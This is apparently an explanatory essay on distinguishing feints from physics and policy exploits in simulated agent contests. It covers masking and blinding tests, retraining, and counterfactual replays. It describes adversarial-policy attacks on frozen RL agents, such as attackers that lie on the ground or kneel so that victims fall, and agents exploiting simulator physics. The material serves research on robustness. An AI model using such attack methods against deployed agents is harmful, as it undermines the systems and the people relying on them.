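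This model leaves out almost everything a wrestler does with its body. It also leaves out the time a charger needs to detect the sidestep. At 2 m/s, a delay of 0.1 s adds 0.2 m to the stopping distance. On the floor with μ = 1.0, that raises the total from 0.20 m to 0.40 m, so the charger leaves the ring instead of stopping inside it. A false signal that delays braking by 0.1 s could therefore add about as much stopping distance as halving the friction.

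A humanoid also has to stay upright. To brake as hard as friction allows without tipping forwards, it has to plant its foot ahead of its centre of mass by μ times the centre's height. With the centre at 0.9 m, that distance is 0.45 m for μ = 0.5 and 0.9 m for μ = 1.0, which is a very long stride. On a floor with good grip, balance may therefore limit its braking before friction does. The low, four-legged ant behaves more like the sliding block.

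The model also omits the opponent's pushes and any sidesteps that would carry the charger along the edge. The code might judge an exit by the torso's position, even when a foot has already crossed the line or is still inside it.

### What a dependence on friction means

Suppose the sidestep works in 70% of simulated bouts with μ = 0.5 and 20% with μ = 1.0. This difference does not make it a physics exploit, because real moves depend on friction too. A football player, for example, can slide into a tackle on wet grass but not on a dry indoor court.

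The box example shows that this test can mislead on its own. Suppose the box has a mass of 20 kg and the push is 100 newtons. Surfing stops once the coefficient of friction between box and floor exceeds about 0.51, because friction then holds the box in place. The trick depends strongly on friction, but its cause is a push that violates mechanics whatever the coefficient.

The experimenter should check whether the move works at any friction coefficient (μ) found on real surfaces, with the other settings also realistic. If the sidestep works for every μ between 0.4 and 0.68, it suits slippery floors. If it works only at μ = 0.02 in a contest meant to take place on a mat, the advantage comes from the simulated mat being more slippery than a real one. The same reasoning applies to body mass, motor strength and surface softness.

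A move's dependence on friction doesn't determine whether it is a feint, because a false signal and a slippery floor can both contribute to the same win.

### Training with varied physics

Experimenters can also try to prevent physics exploits by varying the physics during training. They draw the friction, body masses and contact softness for each bout at random from a chosen range. A trick that needs one exact setting then earns little reward, so training favours moves that work across the range.

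If μ were drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 1.0, the sidestep would succeed against the sliding charger with 0.3 m left in 36% of bouts. If a failed sidestep loses the bout and the wrestler could otherwise win half the time, training would discourage the move. But a policy with memory might learn to detect how slippery the floor is from its first few steps, and sidestep only where it works. This skill would be realistic, since human athletes also test the ground.

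Randomizing a simulator's settings cannot remove an error that is present in all of them, as the hide-and-seek game shows. Baker and colleagues varied the rooms, walls and numbers of objects and agents from game to game, but not the laws of motion, and the seekers still learned to surf. With less variation, the agents went through fewer stages of tactics, so variety may have helped them find the exploit. Varying friction might have made surfing harder on some floors, but the agents could still have pushed themselves through the air on every floor. To prevent this, the designers would have had to change the movement action.

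The range of friction is also hard to choose. The exploit may still work throughout a narrow range, and a very wide range may include settings that allow other exploits. Too much variation can also keep agents from learning at all, as it did for the 2017 kickers, so the range may have to widen gradually during training.

The sidestep may disappear after such training even if it was a realistic feint, because the charger also trains on varied floors. It may learn to brake early everywhere because its grip is unpredictable, and the sidestep would then stop sending it out of the ring. To test whether the sidestep was an exploit or the charger simply adapted, the experimenter can match the original charger with the original wrestler on the new range of floors and count how often the sidestep still works.

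## Testing whether the opponent is beaten through what it sees

Feints and policy exploits both work by changing what the opponent's network receives, so they should fail if the opponent cannot see the attacker. Masking tests this by replacing the numbers that describe the attacker's body with fixed values before they reach the opponent's network. The rules, the physics and both policies stay the same. The attacker can still push, trip or dodge the opponent, but its posture no longer affects what the opponent sees.

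Masking also removes useful information, which usually makes a fighter worse. The experimenter therefore needs an ordinary attacker for comparison, and has to test the opponent against both attackers with and without the mask. If masking helps the opponent against the suspect attacker but hurts it against the ordinary one, the suspect attacker was winning because of what the opponent saw.

### Attackers that never stand up

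In 2019, Gleave and colleagues used masking to explain a strange set of victories. Earlier attacks on trained agents had altered the inputs directly, for instance by adding noise to the pixels of an image. A pedestrian can't edit the images from a self-driving car's camera, but can step in front of the camera. They wanted to know whether an attacker could defeat a trained agent, which they call the victim, just by moving its own body where the victim could see it.

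Each victim was a fighter released by OpenAI, with its network frozen. New attackers trained against each victim for less than 3% as many time steps as the victim had trained, and were rewarded only for winning. They could learn from how the victim behaved in bouts but had no access to the inside of its network. The best of five attackers was kept for each victim, and each pairing played 1000 games.

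In You Shall Not Pass, the attacker played the blocker. It dropped to the ground and never stood up, moving about in contorted positions, and the runner fell over even though the two never touched. Gleave and colleagues then masked the runner by fixing the blocker's position in the runner's observations at a typical starting value. The table shows the blocker's wins.

| Blocker | Normal runner | Masked runner |
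|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blocker from 2017 | 47% | 78% |
| Attacker | 86% | 1% |

The mask lowered the runner's win rate by 31 percentage points against the ordinary blocker and raised it by 85 against the attacker. With 1000 games per pairing, such figures rarely vary by more than three points by chance. A runner that couldn't see the attacker almost always got past it, so the attacker's body was not a physical obstacle.

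These results also rule out a simple ranking of the players, because the masked runner beats the attacker, the attacker beats the normal runner, the normal runner narrowly beats the ordinary blocker, and the ordinary blocker beats the masked runner. A high win rate against one opponent is therefore weak evidence that an agent plays well.

The masking result has held up better than the attacker's 86% win rate. Safe RL Team repeated the experiment in the undated *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, and its attacker won 71% of games, compared with about half for the ordinary blocker. With the same method, Bui and colleagues got 56%, compared with 38% for the ordinary blocker, and Wu and colleagues averaged only slightly over 50%. The attacker's lead over an ordinary blocker ranges from almost nothing to 39 percentage points. But when Safe RL Team masked the runner, the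 runner again beat the attacker in about 99% of games and again did much worse against the ordinary blocker.

In the Kick and Defend examples on Gleave and colleagues' slides, an attacker playing as the defender won 93% of games, while an ordinary defender won 80%. In the repeat, the kicker stayed standing but did not kick the ball before time ran out.

### The kneeling wrestler

An attacker in sumo can't win from the floor, so Gleave and colleagues' attackers learned to kneel. Kneeling won 88% of bouts against the first of three humanoids with frozen policies, usually because the victim fell over while trying to tackle the attacker. It won 62% and 45% against the other two, which was worse than ordinary wrestlers did.

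Kneeling could be a policy exploit, if seeing a kneeling body makes the victim's network choose poor movements. It could also be plain skill, because a low, stable body is hard to knock over and a tackle aimed at an upright opponent might carry the tackler over the top. It is not a feint, because the wrestler doesn't follow it with a different action.

Masking should help to decide between these explanations, but the evidence for sumo is weaker. Gleave and colleagues describe You Shall Not Pass as the clearest case and say the other contests show a similar trend. Safe RL Team also trained kneeling attackers, which won 70%, 12% and 36% of bouts against the three humanoids, but the mask made the victims do worse in those bouts, with the first humanoid's wins against its attacker falling from 37% to 17%.

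The disagreement may come from how each team built the mask. In sumo, a wrestler receives its opponent's position relative to its own. Suppose the mask places an imaginary opponent 1 metre ahead and the wrestler steps forward 0.5 metres. If the imaginary opponent stands still, the distance should fall to 0.5 metres. In the repeat it stayed at 1 metre, so the imaginary opponent backed away as fast as the wrestler advanced, and a wrestler that chased it could have run out of the ring. According to Safe RL Team, Gleave's mask updated the distance as the wrestler moved. That design is better for this test because a real opponent could stand still but could never keep its distance perfectly.

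The repeat's sumo figures have other problems. The win rates of 70% for the attacker and 37% for its victim add up to more than 100%. The humanoids also beat a motionless opponent in only 12–19% of bouts, probably because the code scored falls without contact as draws. These results are too unreliable to overturn Gleave's findings, but they leave it unclear how much of the kneeling wrestler's success came from what its victims saw.

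The attack failed against ants. Gleave and colleagues had predicted this because an attacker can influence fewer inputs with an ant's body (15 joint positions) than with a humanoid's (24). Image classifiers, too, are easier to fool when they have more inputs. But an ant can also make several bad movements and stay up, while a humanoid may fall and lose after one. A proper test of the explanation would have to keep the body the same and hide some of the inputs.

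### Unfamiliar postures and unusual activations

The victims had probably never trained against an opponent that stayed on the floor, so any unfamiliar sight might have disrupted their play. Gleave and colleagues tested this with two controls, an opponent that moved its joints at random and one that exerted no force. Both won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and sumo. They won 30–50% in Kick and Defend, so a trained adversary's high win rate is weaker evidence in that game.

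The attackers therefore defeated the runner with particular movements they had learned, not merely by being an unfamiliar body on the floor. In a 2020 interview on the podcast AXRP, Gleave called these movements a "very specific type of behavior that triggers a glitch or a bug" in the victim's policy.

Gleave and colleagues also recorded the victims' activations, the values a network computes between its inputs and its output, and combined 128 of them at each time step. They fitted a mixture of 20 Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions to the activations from 20,000 time steps of play against one ordinary opponent. They then used this model to estimate how likely the victims' activations were against other opponents.

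Activations were least likely during play against the attackers, but they were only slightly more likely against the random opponent, which almost never won in two of the three contests. Unusual activations therefore accompany the attack but do not explain why it works. Gleave and colleagues also mapped one kicker's activations in two dimensions. The activations were more spread out against the attacker than against the random opponent, which suggests that the attacker drove the kicker's network into a greater variety of unusual states.

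Activations could still give a hint about a suspected feint. The signal in a feint copies a real attack, so the victim's activations during the signal should resemble those it has when real attacks begin. During a policy exploit, they are likely to look unusual. The hint is least reliable in humanoid sumo, where ordinary wrestlers from other training runs produced activations in the victim as unlikely as those produced by the random opponent, so treating every unusual activation as a sign of an exploit would misclassify ordinary matches.

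### What masking leaves open

Masking can show that a win depends on what the opponent sees, but it can't separate a feint from a policy exploit, because both need the opponent to see the attacker. *Defending against adversarial policies*, an early proposal for protecting trained agents, compares the attacks to startling a cat with a cucumber, which arguably works because the cucumber looks like a snake. A blindfold would prevent the jump whether the cat mistakes the cucumber for a snake or has a reflex that any long green object sets off.

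The reason to call the You Shall Not Pass attack a policy exploit is that the runner fell over beside a blocker that was already on the ground and had not touched it. Falling would not help against anything the blocker might do next from the ground, so the runner was not responding sensibly to a false signal. If the runner had swerved to one side and the blocker had then caught it on the other, the blocker would have been feinting, though masking could have produced the same win rates.

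Masking can also miss feints. In the small game with a lean, an attacker that always switches wins 80% of bouts against a defender that always commits. A masked defender can't react to the lean, so in effect it waits, and the attacker's win rate drops to 40%, which makes this feint easy to detect. But at the game's equilibrium, the attacker wins 51% of bouts whether the defender commits or waits. Masking the defender would not change that rate, even though the attacker fakes in three bouts out of seven.

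The test therefore finds feints mainly when the opponent relies too heavily on the signal. Gleave and colleagues note that extra information never harms an ideal reasoner, which can ignore anything misleading. A runner whose win rate rises from 14% to 99% when it can no longer see its opponent is very far from ideal. A well-trained defender might be close enough to ideal that a real feint would barely affect its overall win rate.

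### Blinding the attacker

The reverse test hides the victim from the attacker. The victim can still see the attacker move, but the attacker can't adjust its movements to what the victim does. In 2022, Bui and colleagues took attackers that had trained with normal sight and set all their inputs about the victim to zero. Each entry in the table gives the percentage of 1000 bouts with sight, then without it.

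| Attacker | Humanoid sumo, wins | Humanoid sumo, draws | You Shall Not Pass, wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary opponent from 2017 | 7 → 3 | 0 → 4 | 38 → 1 |
| Gleave and colleagues' method | 22 → 0 | 39 → 83 | 56 → 48 |
| Guo and colleagues' method | 36 → 1 | 41 → 61 | 68 → 65 |
| Bui and colleagues' method | 73 → 69 | 15 → 14 | 58 → 62 |
| The same with the enhanced imitator | 72 → 66 | 15 → 14 | 67 → 68 |

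The policies of Bui's two sumo attackers still received the imitator's forecast of the victim's next action, so the test can't show that these attackers win without information about the victim, even though they seemed hardly to need to see it. Bui and colleagues set up the test to show how useful the forecast is, and the comparison is reasonable for that purpose. The other three attackers had no such forecast, so only their results bear on whether attackers can win without information about the victim.

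In sumo, the attackers that used Gleave's and Guo's methods almost completely stopped winning when they could no longer see the victim. Gleave's attacker also lost less often, in 17% of bouts instead of 39%, and most of its bouts became draws. In some of those draws, the victim may still have fallen over untouched, since Bui's contest seems to have scored such falls as draws. If so, the attack could have kept working after the attacker was blinded, and only the recorded result would have changed.

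You Shall Not Pass has no draws, which makes the results easier to interpret. The ordinary blocker wins only 1% of games when it can't see the runner. Under the same condition, Gleave's attacker still wins 48%, down from 56%, and Guo's wins 65%, down from 68%. The attackers' movements on the ground work about equally well whatever the runner is doing, which suggests that they win because seeing them upsets the runner's network, rather than because they time their movements to the runner's.

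Bui and colleagues also report results for Kick and Defend, but all five attackers have exactly the same percentages with and without sight. Even if blinding made no difference, separate sets of 1000 random bouts would match this closely less than once in a thousand attempts. Perhaps the blinding did not take effect in that contest, or someone copied the figures from one table to the other. Either way, these results are not evidence that the attackers perform as well without sight.

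Replacing a fighter's observations of its opponent with zeros is also a crude way to blind it. If positions are relative, zeros place the victim exactly on top of the attacker, which can't happen in a real bout and could disrupt the attacker's own balance. It would be better to give the attacker a recording of the victim's movements from another bout, so that the inputs look normal but carry no information about the current fight.

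An attacker that wins without seeing its victim can still be feinting. A kicker could lean left for 0.3 seconds and then always shoot right, and this would work against any goalkeeper that reliably dives within 0.2 seconds of a lean. But sight makes a feint more valuable when the opponent sometimes waits. In the small game, suppose the attacker can see what the defender has done before it chooses. It switches against a commitment and goes on against a wait. If the defender still commits 2/7 of the time, the attacker wins

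0.8 × 2/7 + 0.6 × 5/7 ≈ 0.66

or 66% of bouts, compared with 51% when it has to choose without looking. A feinting agent that could have learned to watch its opponent would therefore usually have done so, and blinding should make it worse.

### Reading the two tests together

The table combines the two tests. "Less often" means a clear drop compared with how the same change affects an ordinary fighter's results.

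| | Attacker wins less often when blinded | Attacker wins about as often when blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Wins less often against a masked opponent | A feint timed to the opponent's response, or a policy exploit that the attacker has to steer | A policy exploit that works as a fixed display, or a feint with fixed timing |
| Wins about as often, or more often, against a masked opponent | Skill that needs aim, such as tackling or blocking | Strength or stability, or a rule or physics exploit that needs no aim |

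The ordinary blocker belongs in the bottom left cell because it wins more often against a masked runner and hardly ever wins when blinded. The attackers on the ground belong in the top right, based on Gleave's masking results and Bui's blinding results. Those results come from attackers trained separately with the same method, so running both tests on one saved attacker would give stronger evidence. The kneeling wrestler can't be placed yet because its masking result is uncertain and draws obscure its blinding result.

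The table's main weakness is that it puts simple evasion, such as a sumo sidestep that dodges a charge, in the top left cell with the feint. When the charger is masked, it runs at the imaginary opponent, so the sidestep wins less often. The sidestep also wins less often when the dodging wrestler is blind, because that wrestler can't tell when to move. Masking the charger only during the suspected signal helps separate evasion from a feint, because the charger can still see where its opponent is for the rest of the bout.

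The test can also make the opposite mistake and miss a real feint that works through touch, because a masked fighter still receives the contact forces on its own body. A wrestler could push its opponent's left shoulder, wait for it to brace against the push, and then pull. This meets the conditions for a feint, but masking would not block it because the false signal arrives through contact. Balanced feints, like those at the equilibrium of the small game, also end up in the bottom row.

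The mask itself can also decide bouts. An opponent whose network has never received a constant view may stumble, and the attacker then appears to win by strength. Opponents with memory are probably more at risk, because they compare successive views, which never change under the mask. Testing the masked opponent against an ordinary fighter shows roughly how much harm the mask does in general, though it may do more harm in the situations that a particular attacker creates.

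### Retraining the victim

If an attack depends on a flaw in the victim's network, further training might remove the flaw. Gleave and colleagues tried this in the game You Shall Not Pass. Training the runner only against the attacker cut the attacker's wins from 87% to around 10%, but the runner lost its ability to get past an ordinary blocker. Wu and colleagues had the same problem when they retrained victims against their own attackers.

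Mixing the opponents worked better. In *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020), the runner trained for 20 million steps, playing half its games against the attacker and half against an ordinary blocker. It resisted the attacker about as well as a runner trained only against the attacker, and the ordinary blocker's wins rose only from 48% to 57%.

That rise of nine points bears on whether the attack was a feint or an exploit. An opponent that learns to ignore a feint does worse in other play, because the same signal sometimes precedes a real attack. Losing a reaction that never helped it should do no such harm. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the original runner relied on features of its opponent's position that are useful against ordinary blockers but easy to manipulate. If so, the attack partly exploited sensible cues, and the line between exploit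 and feint is less sharp than the runner's collapse suggests. But fine-tuning can also damage skills unrelated to the attack. To separate these two explanations, an experimenter could give another copy of the runner the same amount of extra training without the attacker and see whether it also gets worse.

Gleave and colleagues then froze the retrained runners and trained new attackers against them. According to their slides, the new attacker beat the retrained runner in 88% of games and the original runner in 76%. The first attacker had made the runner fall without contact, while the new one lay flat on the ground and tripped it. The retraining therefore had some effect, because the attacker now had to use its body as an obstacle. Tripping looks much more like ordinary skill, and masking the retrained runner would be a quick way to check.

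Bui and colleagues report better results from retraining. Their runner's win rate against the enhanced attacker rose from 33% to 88%, and their Kick and Defend player's rose from 10% to 91%. Both also improved against ordinary opponents, from 62% to 72% and from 71% to 87%. But the attackers in these bouts had trained against the original victims. Gleave's hardened runner also looked safe until it met an attacker trained specifically to beat it, so Bui's figures don't measure how exploitable the retrained victims still were.

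### Attacks and defences since then

Later attackers have targeted the victim's perception more directly. Wu and colleagues trained an attacker to prefer movements that change the victim's actions a lot while barely changing what the victim sees. They estimated when the victim's action depended most on the attacker's body, and gave this goal more weight at those moments. The attacker won about 60% of games in You Shall Not Pass, compared with about 50% for Gleave's method in the same tests. With random weights it won only about 40%, so the choice of moments mattered.

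This goal tends to produce policy exploits, since a sound policy rarely needs a very different action for a nearly identical view. Physical contests have exceptions. A small shift of the hips can reveal which way a runner will turn, and a defender is right to react strongly to it. An attacker trained by Wu's method might therefore discover a feint by looking for such cues.

Work from 2025 shows that agents trained by self-play are still vulnerable, although the clearest results come from other games. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports an attack on a frozen policy for Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. The policy earned a reward of 240 with a copy of itself and 4.6 with the adversarial partner. An attacker in a cooperative game can always ruin the result by refusing to do its share, which reveals nothing about the victim. The paper's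 method rules out such self-sabotage, so the collapse points to a weakness in the frozen policy. However, Overcooked involves no balance or momentum, and a partner's failure to coordinate differs from a wrestler's fall.

Simple retraining also failed in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where the attack comes from neutral agents that share the victims' environment. The researchers retrained the victims against three such agents with fixed policies. The victims' training never settled, and they became much worse at their normal task even when they were not under attack.

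The same paper describes a defence called PATROL as effective in zero-sum contests between one victim and one attacker, such as sumo. PATROL treats training as a game in which one side commits to a policy and the other responds to it. But the researchers consider its assumptions about what the defender knows in advance unrealistic, and report that the protection breaks down against retrained attackers when the number of attackers changes. The first objection matters more here because sumo always has a single attacker.

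The hardest test of repeated retraining has been in the board game Go. In *Iterated adversarial training*, researchers alternately trained a Go program and an attacker for nine rounds. A newly trained attacker still won 81% of games when the program used 512 steps of search per move. With 4096 steps, the attacker won only 4%, so the extra search protected the program better than the nine rounds of training had. The wrestlers have no equivalent defense, because their networks choose each action directly from the current inputs and memory without searching ahead.

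Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, made a real Unitree G1 humanoid steadier on difficult ground by training it against a network that disturbed its inputs and joint commands. That network could alter the robot's inputs directly, which no opponent in a ring can do, so the result doesn't show whether the robot would stay standing when an opponent kneels in front of it.

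## Testing whether the false signal causes the mistake

Masking an opponent's view for a whole bout hides any false signal, but it also hides everything useful the opponent could have seen. A more precise test hides only the suspected false signal. Simulators allow this because an experimenter can save a bout and continue it from the same moment, once with the signal visible and once with it hidden.

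### Two continuations of one bout

In one version of the sumo sidestep, a wrestler near the edge braces as if for a collision, its opponent charges, and the wrestler steps aside. The experimenter saves the bout just before the bracing and continues it twice from that point, the first time unchanged. The second time, the wrestler still braces, but the opponent's policy receives a recording of a neutral movement, such as a wrestler shifting its weight. The opponent gets its true view back when the bracing ends.

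Bracing may help the wrestler physically, for instance by planting its feet, and the wrestler keeps that benefit in both continuations. If the opponent charges less often and the wrestler wins less often in the second continuation, the difference comes from what the opponent saw. Preventing the wrestler from bracing would not show this, because it would remove both the signal and the planted feet.

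Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023) formalised the same idea in *Agent-Specific Effects*, using a hospital example. An AI system suggests a treatment for sepsis, and a clinician can override it. To find how much of the suggestion's effect comes from how the clinician responds to it, they work out what would happen if the clinician saw a different suggestion while the original one stayed in force.

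For longer sequences, their method makes the responding agent take the actions it would have taken after the alternative. That would work badly in sumo, because joint forces that kept the charger upright in one bout could topple it in another where its body is in a slightly different position. Replacing the view avoids this problem because the charger's policy keeps balancing its body.

The signal and the physical effect can also depend on each other. These invented win rates for the wrestler cover all four combinations:

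| | Opponent sees bracing | Opponent sees a neutral movement |
|---|---|---|
| Wrestler braces | 60% | 45% |
| Wrestler makes the neutral movement | 50% | 42% |

Hiding the bracing from the opponent lowers the wrestler's chance of winning by 15 percentage points. Removing the bracing while the opponent still sees it lowers it by 10. Removing both lowers it by only 18, not 25, because the opponent's charge helps the wrestler more when the wrestler's feet are planted. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) proves a formula that avoids this double counting. In the sumo example, the formula measures the physical effect after the signal has been removed, which gives 15 + 3 = 18. The paper tests the method on a simple grid game and a sepsis simulator, not on fighters.

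### What to save and what to replace

Along with the two bodies, the saved state must include the random number generators, the time remaining and any record that affects the result, such as whether the wrestlers have touched.

If the opponent's policy is recurrent, both continuations should start from the memory the network held when the state was saved, as well as from the same posture. With a blank memory, a charger might not notice that the wrestler has slowed down. Memory left over from the first continuation would already contain traces of the fake when the second began. After the start, the memory should update freely, because anything it retains about the fake is part of the signal's effect.

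Saving the physics state is routine, and MagBotSim's *Restoring the MuJoCo State* gives code for comparing planning methods from one starting configuration. But Genesis World's *Checkpoints* warns that saving numbers at 32-bit precision may lose about 0.000002 in accuracy. If such an error doubled every 10 time steps, it would reach about 0.002 after 100. The experimenter should first restore a bout, continue it without changes, and check that it ends as it did originally.

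The choice of moments to save can bias the result. If the experimenter saved only bouts that the wrestler won by sidestepping, an exact replay would always end in a win, and any change could only lower the win rate. The sample should include every moment at which the bracing starts, whatever happened next.

The neutral movement should come from ordinary bouts at a similar distance from the opponent. Replacing only the wrestler's posture and keeping its true position is safest, because otherwise the wrestler will seem to jump when the true view returns. As a control, the experimenter can replace the bracing with a recording of bracing from another bout. If the opponent stumbles at that too, the replacement itself is hurting the opponent's performance.

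The experimenter can also replace the signal one part at a time. In *Detection of deceptive motions in rugby from visual motion cues*, Lynch, Olivier and colleagues (2019) used virtual reality to show defenders either an attacker's centre of gravity alone or the centre of gravity with the body parts. In a simulated bout, one could let the opponent see the real leg movements and replace only the trunk's, to find which part of the movement misleads the opponent.

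### Two measures

The experimenter measures how often the opponent commits and how often the suspected feinter wins, with both the true view and the neutral view. For each measure, the experimenter then subtracts the neutral-view rate from the true-view rate.

Commitment needs a definition that does not depend on who won. *Action inhibition in a sport-specific paradigm* (Wickemeyer, Güldenpenning and Weigelt, 2024) measured it in people watching a video of a basketball jump shot. Participants had to release a key as the ball left the player's fingertips, but in a quarter of trials the video stopped early and they had to keep the key pressed. The study adjusted the stopping moment until participants succeeded in half of these trials. This point of no return came 187 milliseconds before the ball's release, or 177 milliseconds in a second experiment that turned the shot into a fake.

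To find the same point for a charging wrestler, the experimenter saves the bout at several moments during the charge, makes the other wrestler step aside at each, and counts how often the charger still stops inside the ring. The charger is committed once it stops in fewer than half of the continuations. The same limit may explain why fakes work so well on professional basketball players. Wickemeyer and colleagues cite an analysis of NBA games in which 73% of shot fakes succeeded.

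If wins and commitments both rise when the opponent can see the bracing, the signal causes the commitments and the wrestler probably benefits from them. If only wins rise, seeing the bracing harms the opponent in some other way, as when a runner topples beside a blocker lying on the floor. If only commitments rise, the opponent falls for the fake but the wrestler fails to take advantage of it.

The paired test can distinguish simple evasion from a feint, which whole-bout masking could not do. Simple evasion leaves both measures near zero, because the charger would have run at its opponent anyway. The paired test can also detect a well-balanced feint that masking misses. At the equilibrium of the small game with a lean, the attacker wins about 51% of the time when it fakes and the defender sees the lean, and 40% when it fakes and the defender does not see the lean and waits.

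### An example with invented counts

Suppose an experimenter saves one moment of bracing from each of 400 bouts and runs one pair of continuations from each saved moment. The counts here are invented.

| Result | In both continuations | Only when the opponent sees the bracing | Only when it sees the neutral movement | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent commits | 130 | 150 | 30 | 90 |
| Wrestler wins | 130 | 110 | 50 | 110 |

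The opponent commits in 280 bouts (70%) when it sees the bracing and in 160 (40%) when it does not, a change of 30 percentage points. The wrestler wins 240 bouts (60%) when the opponent sees the bracing and 180 (45%) when it does not, a change of 15 points.

The sampling error depends on the pairs whose two results differ. If b pairs differ in one direction, c in the other, and there are n pairs in all, the standard error of the change is

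√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The standard error is √(180 − 36)/400, or 3.0 points, for commitments and about 3.1 points for wins. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors each way, so it runs from about 24 to 36 points for commitments and from 9 to 21 for wins. Chance alone is a poor explanation for either change.

To see whether the wins come through the commitments, the experimenter can split the same pairs by how the opponent responded.

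| Opponent's response | Pairs | Wins with bracing seen | Wins with neutral movement seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits only when it sees the bracing | 150 | 115 | 50 |
| Commits only when it sees the neutral movement | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Same in both | 220 | 115 | 110 |

The results fit the pattern that a feint should produce. Nearly all the extra wins come from the 150 pairs in which the opponent committed only in response to the bracing, and the wrestler's results hardly changed when the opponent's response stayed the same.

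Some pairs will differ only because the policies draw their actions at random. The experimenter can find out how many by running pairs of unchanged continuations with different random numbers. The error formula assumes that the pairs are independent, so 400 pairs from four saved moments would provide much less information than 400 pairs from separate bouts.

### Whether the movement meant anything

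The paired test shows that seeing the bracing makes the opponent charge, but the charge could still be a meaningless reflex. The bracing is a feint only if it normally comes before standing firm, the action to which a charge is a good response.

An experimenter can check this by training a separate program to predict a wrestler's next action from its movement so far. The program trains on ordinary bouts, labelled with what the wrestler did in the following half-second. These bouts should involve fighters like those the opponent trained against, because the opponent learned from them what a movement usually leads to. The program should receive only the information the opponent receives, and its accuracy should be measured on bouts left out of its training data.

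Suppose wrestlers near the edge stand firm in 50% of ordinary cases, but the predictor gives an 80% chance of standing firm when the wrestler braces during the suspected fake. Bracing then signals that the wrestler will stand firm, and the sidestep makes that signal false. If the prediction stays at 50%, bracing gives no such signal. The experimenter must also check that the training data include similar movements, since a predictor can produce confident but worthless predictions for postures it wasn't trained on.

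Sometimes there may be nothing for a predictor to learn. *Extending Research on Deception in Sport* describes a study of penalty throws in which skilled players sometimes used a similar movement for different parts of the goal. This is disguise, because the movement hides the target without indicating a false one.

A very good predictor may detect a fake that fools the opponent, so it may not predict the false action even when the move is a feint. A simpler predictor, or one limited to the body parts that influence the opponent most, could show what a fighter that is easier to fool would expect.

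In some simulations, the experimenter can read the opponent's guess directly. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains* (2023) describes a pirate that tries to intercept an agent carrying a valuable asset. The pirate estimates the probability of each possible destination and heads for the most likely one. An honest agent gave its goal away early, while a deceptive one led the pirate towards a false goal. A wrestler's network has no such list of probabilities, so the experimenter has to infer what it predicts.

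### Cutting off the view in sport

Sports scientists test what observers can infer from a movement by cutting off the view before the action is complete. In *Detecting Deception in Movement*, Brault, Bideau and colleagues (2012) showed virtual rugby attackers to 14 professional players and 14 novices and asked which way each attacker would run. The view ended either when the attacker's foot landed before the first change of direction or 100, 200 or 300 milliseconds later.

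At the 100-millisecond cut-off, the professionals judged about 82% of the deceptive runs correctly and the novices about 24%. Guessing would have given 50%, so the movement misled the novices. At the same cut-off, the novices judged about 97% of the honest runs correctly. They knew what the movement usually meant, and relying on that knowledge led them to the wrong answer when the movement was fake.

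Brault and colleagues also linked the difference to the attacker's body movements. Novices' judgements followed the turn of the upper trunk more closely, while experts' followed the sideways movement of the centre of mass, which is harder to fake. In a second experiment, 12 experts and 12 novices moved to intercept the attacker. Novices first moved the wrong way in 42% of deceptive runs and experts in 14%. Experts waited about 268 milliseconds before moving, compared with 193 for novices.

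These figures come from deceptive runs that the researchers chose because they had made a real defender shift at least 5 centimetres the wrong way, so they don't show how often an average sidestep succeeds. The virtual attacker replayed a recording and could not take advantage of a defender's mistake. The experiments therefore measure how defenders respond to a false signal better than how much an attacker gains from it.

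The experimenter can apply the same cut-offs to an action predictor. If it predicts the false action at 100 milliseconds and the true one at 300, the experimenter learns how long the signal misleads. An opponent that must commit to a response within that time has to rely on misleading information.

A simulated opponent's response may also start before it visibly moves. In *Early postural dynamics reveal the rapid processing of fake social cues* (2026), Güldenpenning, Schulze Frielinghaus and colleagues recorded sideways shifts in the pressure under people's feet as they responded to basketball head fakes. A physics engine already calculates the forces under a simulated wrestler's feet, so collecting this measure takes almost no extra work.

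### The nearest tests on simulated players

No published study of sumo, boxing or fencing agents appears to have run paired continuations or replaced only the signal. Liu and Peng built feints into their boxers and measured rewards. *Control strategies for physically simulated characters performing two player competitive sports* presents boxers and fencers that show tactical behaviour, and evaluates them by comparing training set-ups and removing parts of the method. For *VirtualFencer* (2025), professional fencers commented on a simulated opponent they had faced. One was impressed that it advanced in stages and varied its distance instead of just chasing. Such comments can identify moves worth testing, but they do not show what caused an opponent's mistake.

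The closest methods come from football. Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021), in *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, trained humanoids to play two against two in MuJoCo. To find what influenced a player, they took a starting position, moved one object to a random place on the pitch, and compared the player's action probabilities before and after. Their measure for an object b is

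CPD(π, b) = E[D(π(· | view with b moved) ‖ π(· | original view))]

where π is the player's policy, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and E is the average over many positions. CPD stands for counterfactual policy divergence.

After about five hours of training, moving the ball changed the policy 40 times as much as moving the teammate and 700 times as much as moving either opponent. By the end, the ball's influence was less than 5 times the teammate's and 10 times an opponent's. The players now responded much more to other players, which they must do before anyone can fool them.

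This comparison uses only the policy's outputs, without running the physics forward, so it isolates the effect of what the player sees. But it covers only one time step. Liu and colleagues also set the recurrent memory to a random initial state, which made the two views comparable but removed the history that a feint relies on. An opponent placed at random on the pitch is also not making a false movement. To adapt the measure to sumo, one would keep the saved memory, replace the bracing with a neutral movement, and track the action probabilities through the whole fake.

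Liu and colleagues also set up a short game in which one attacker started with the ball and a teammate waited on a randomly chosen wing. By the end of training, the attacker kicked the ball towards the teammate's side 60% of the time. An experimenter could likewise start many sumo matches with a wrestler near the edge, which would be easier than waiting for that situation to arise.

In their other analysis, they trained linear classifiers to read facts about the game from the memory of a player's network, and compared them with classifiers that read the raw inputs. It was easier to identify the player closest to the ball from the memory than from the raw inputs, but harder to detect a teammate's fall. They also predicted future events from the memory, more accurately for stronger players.

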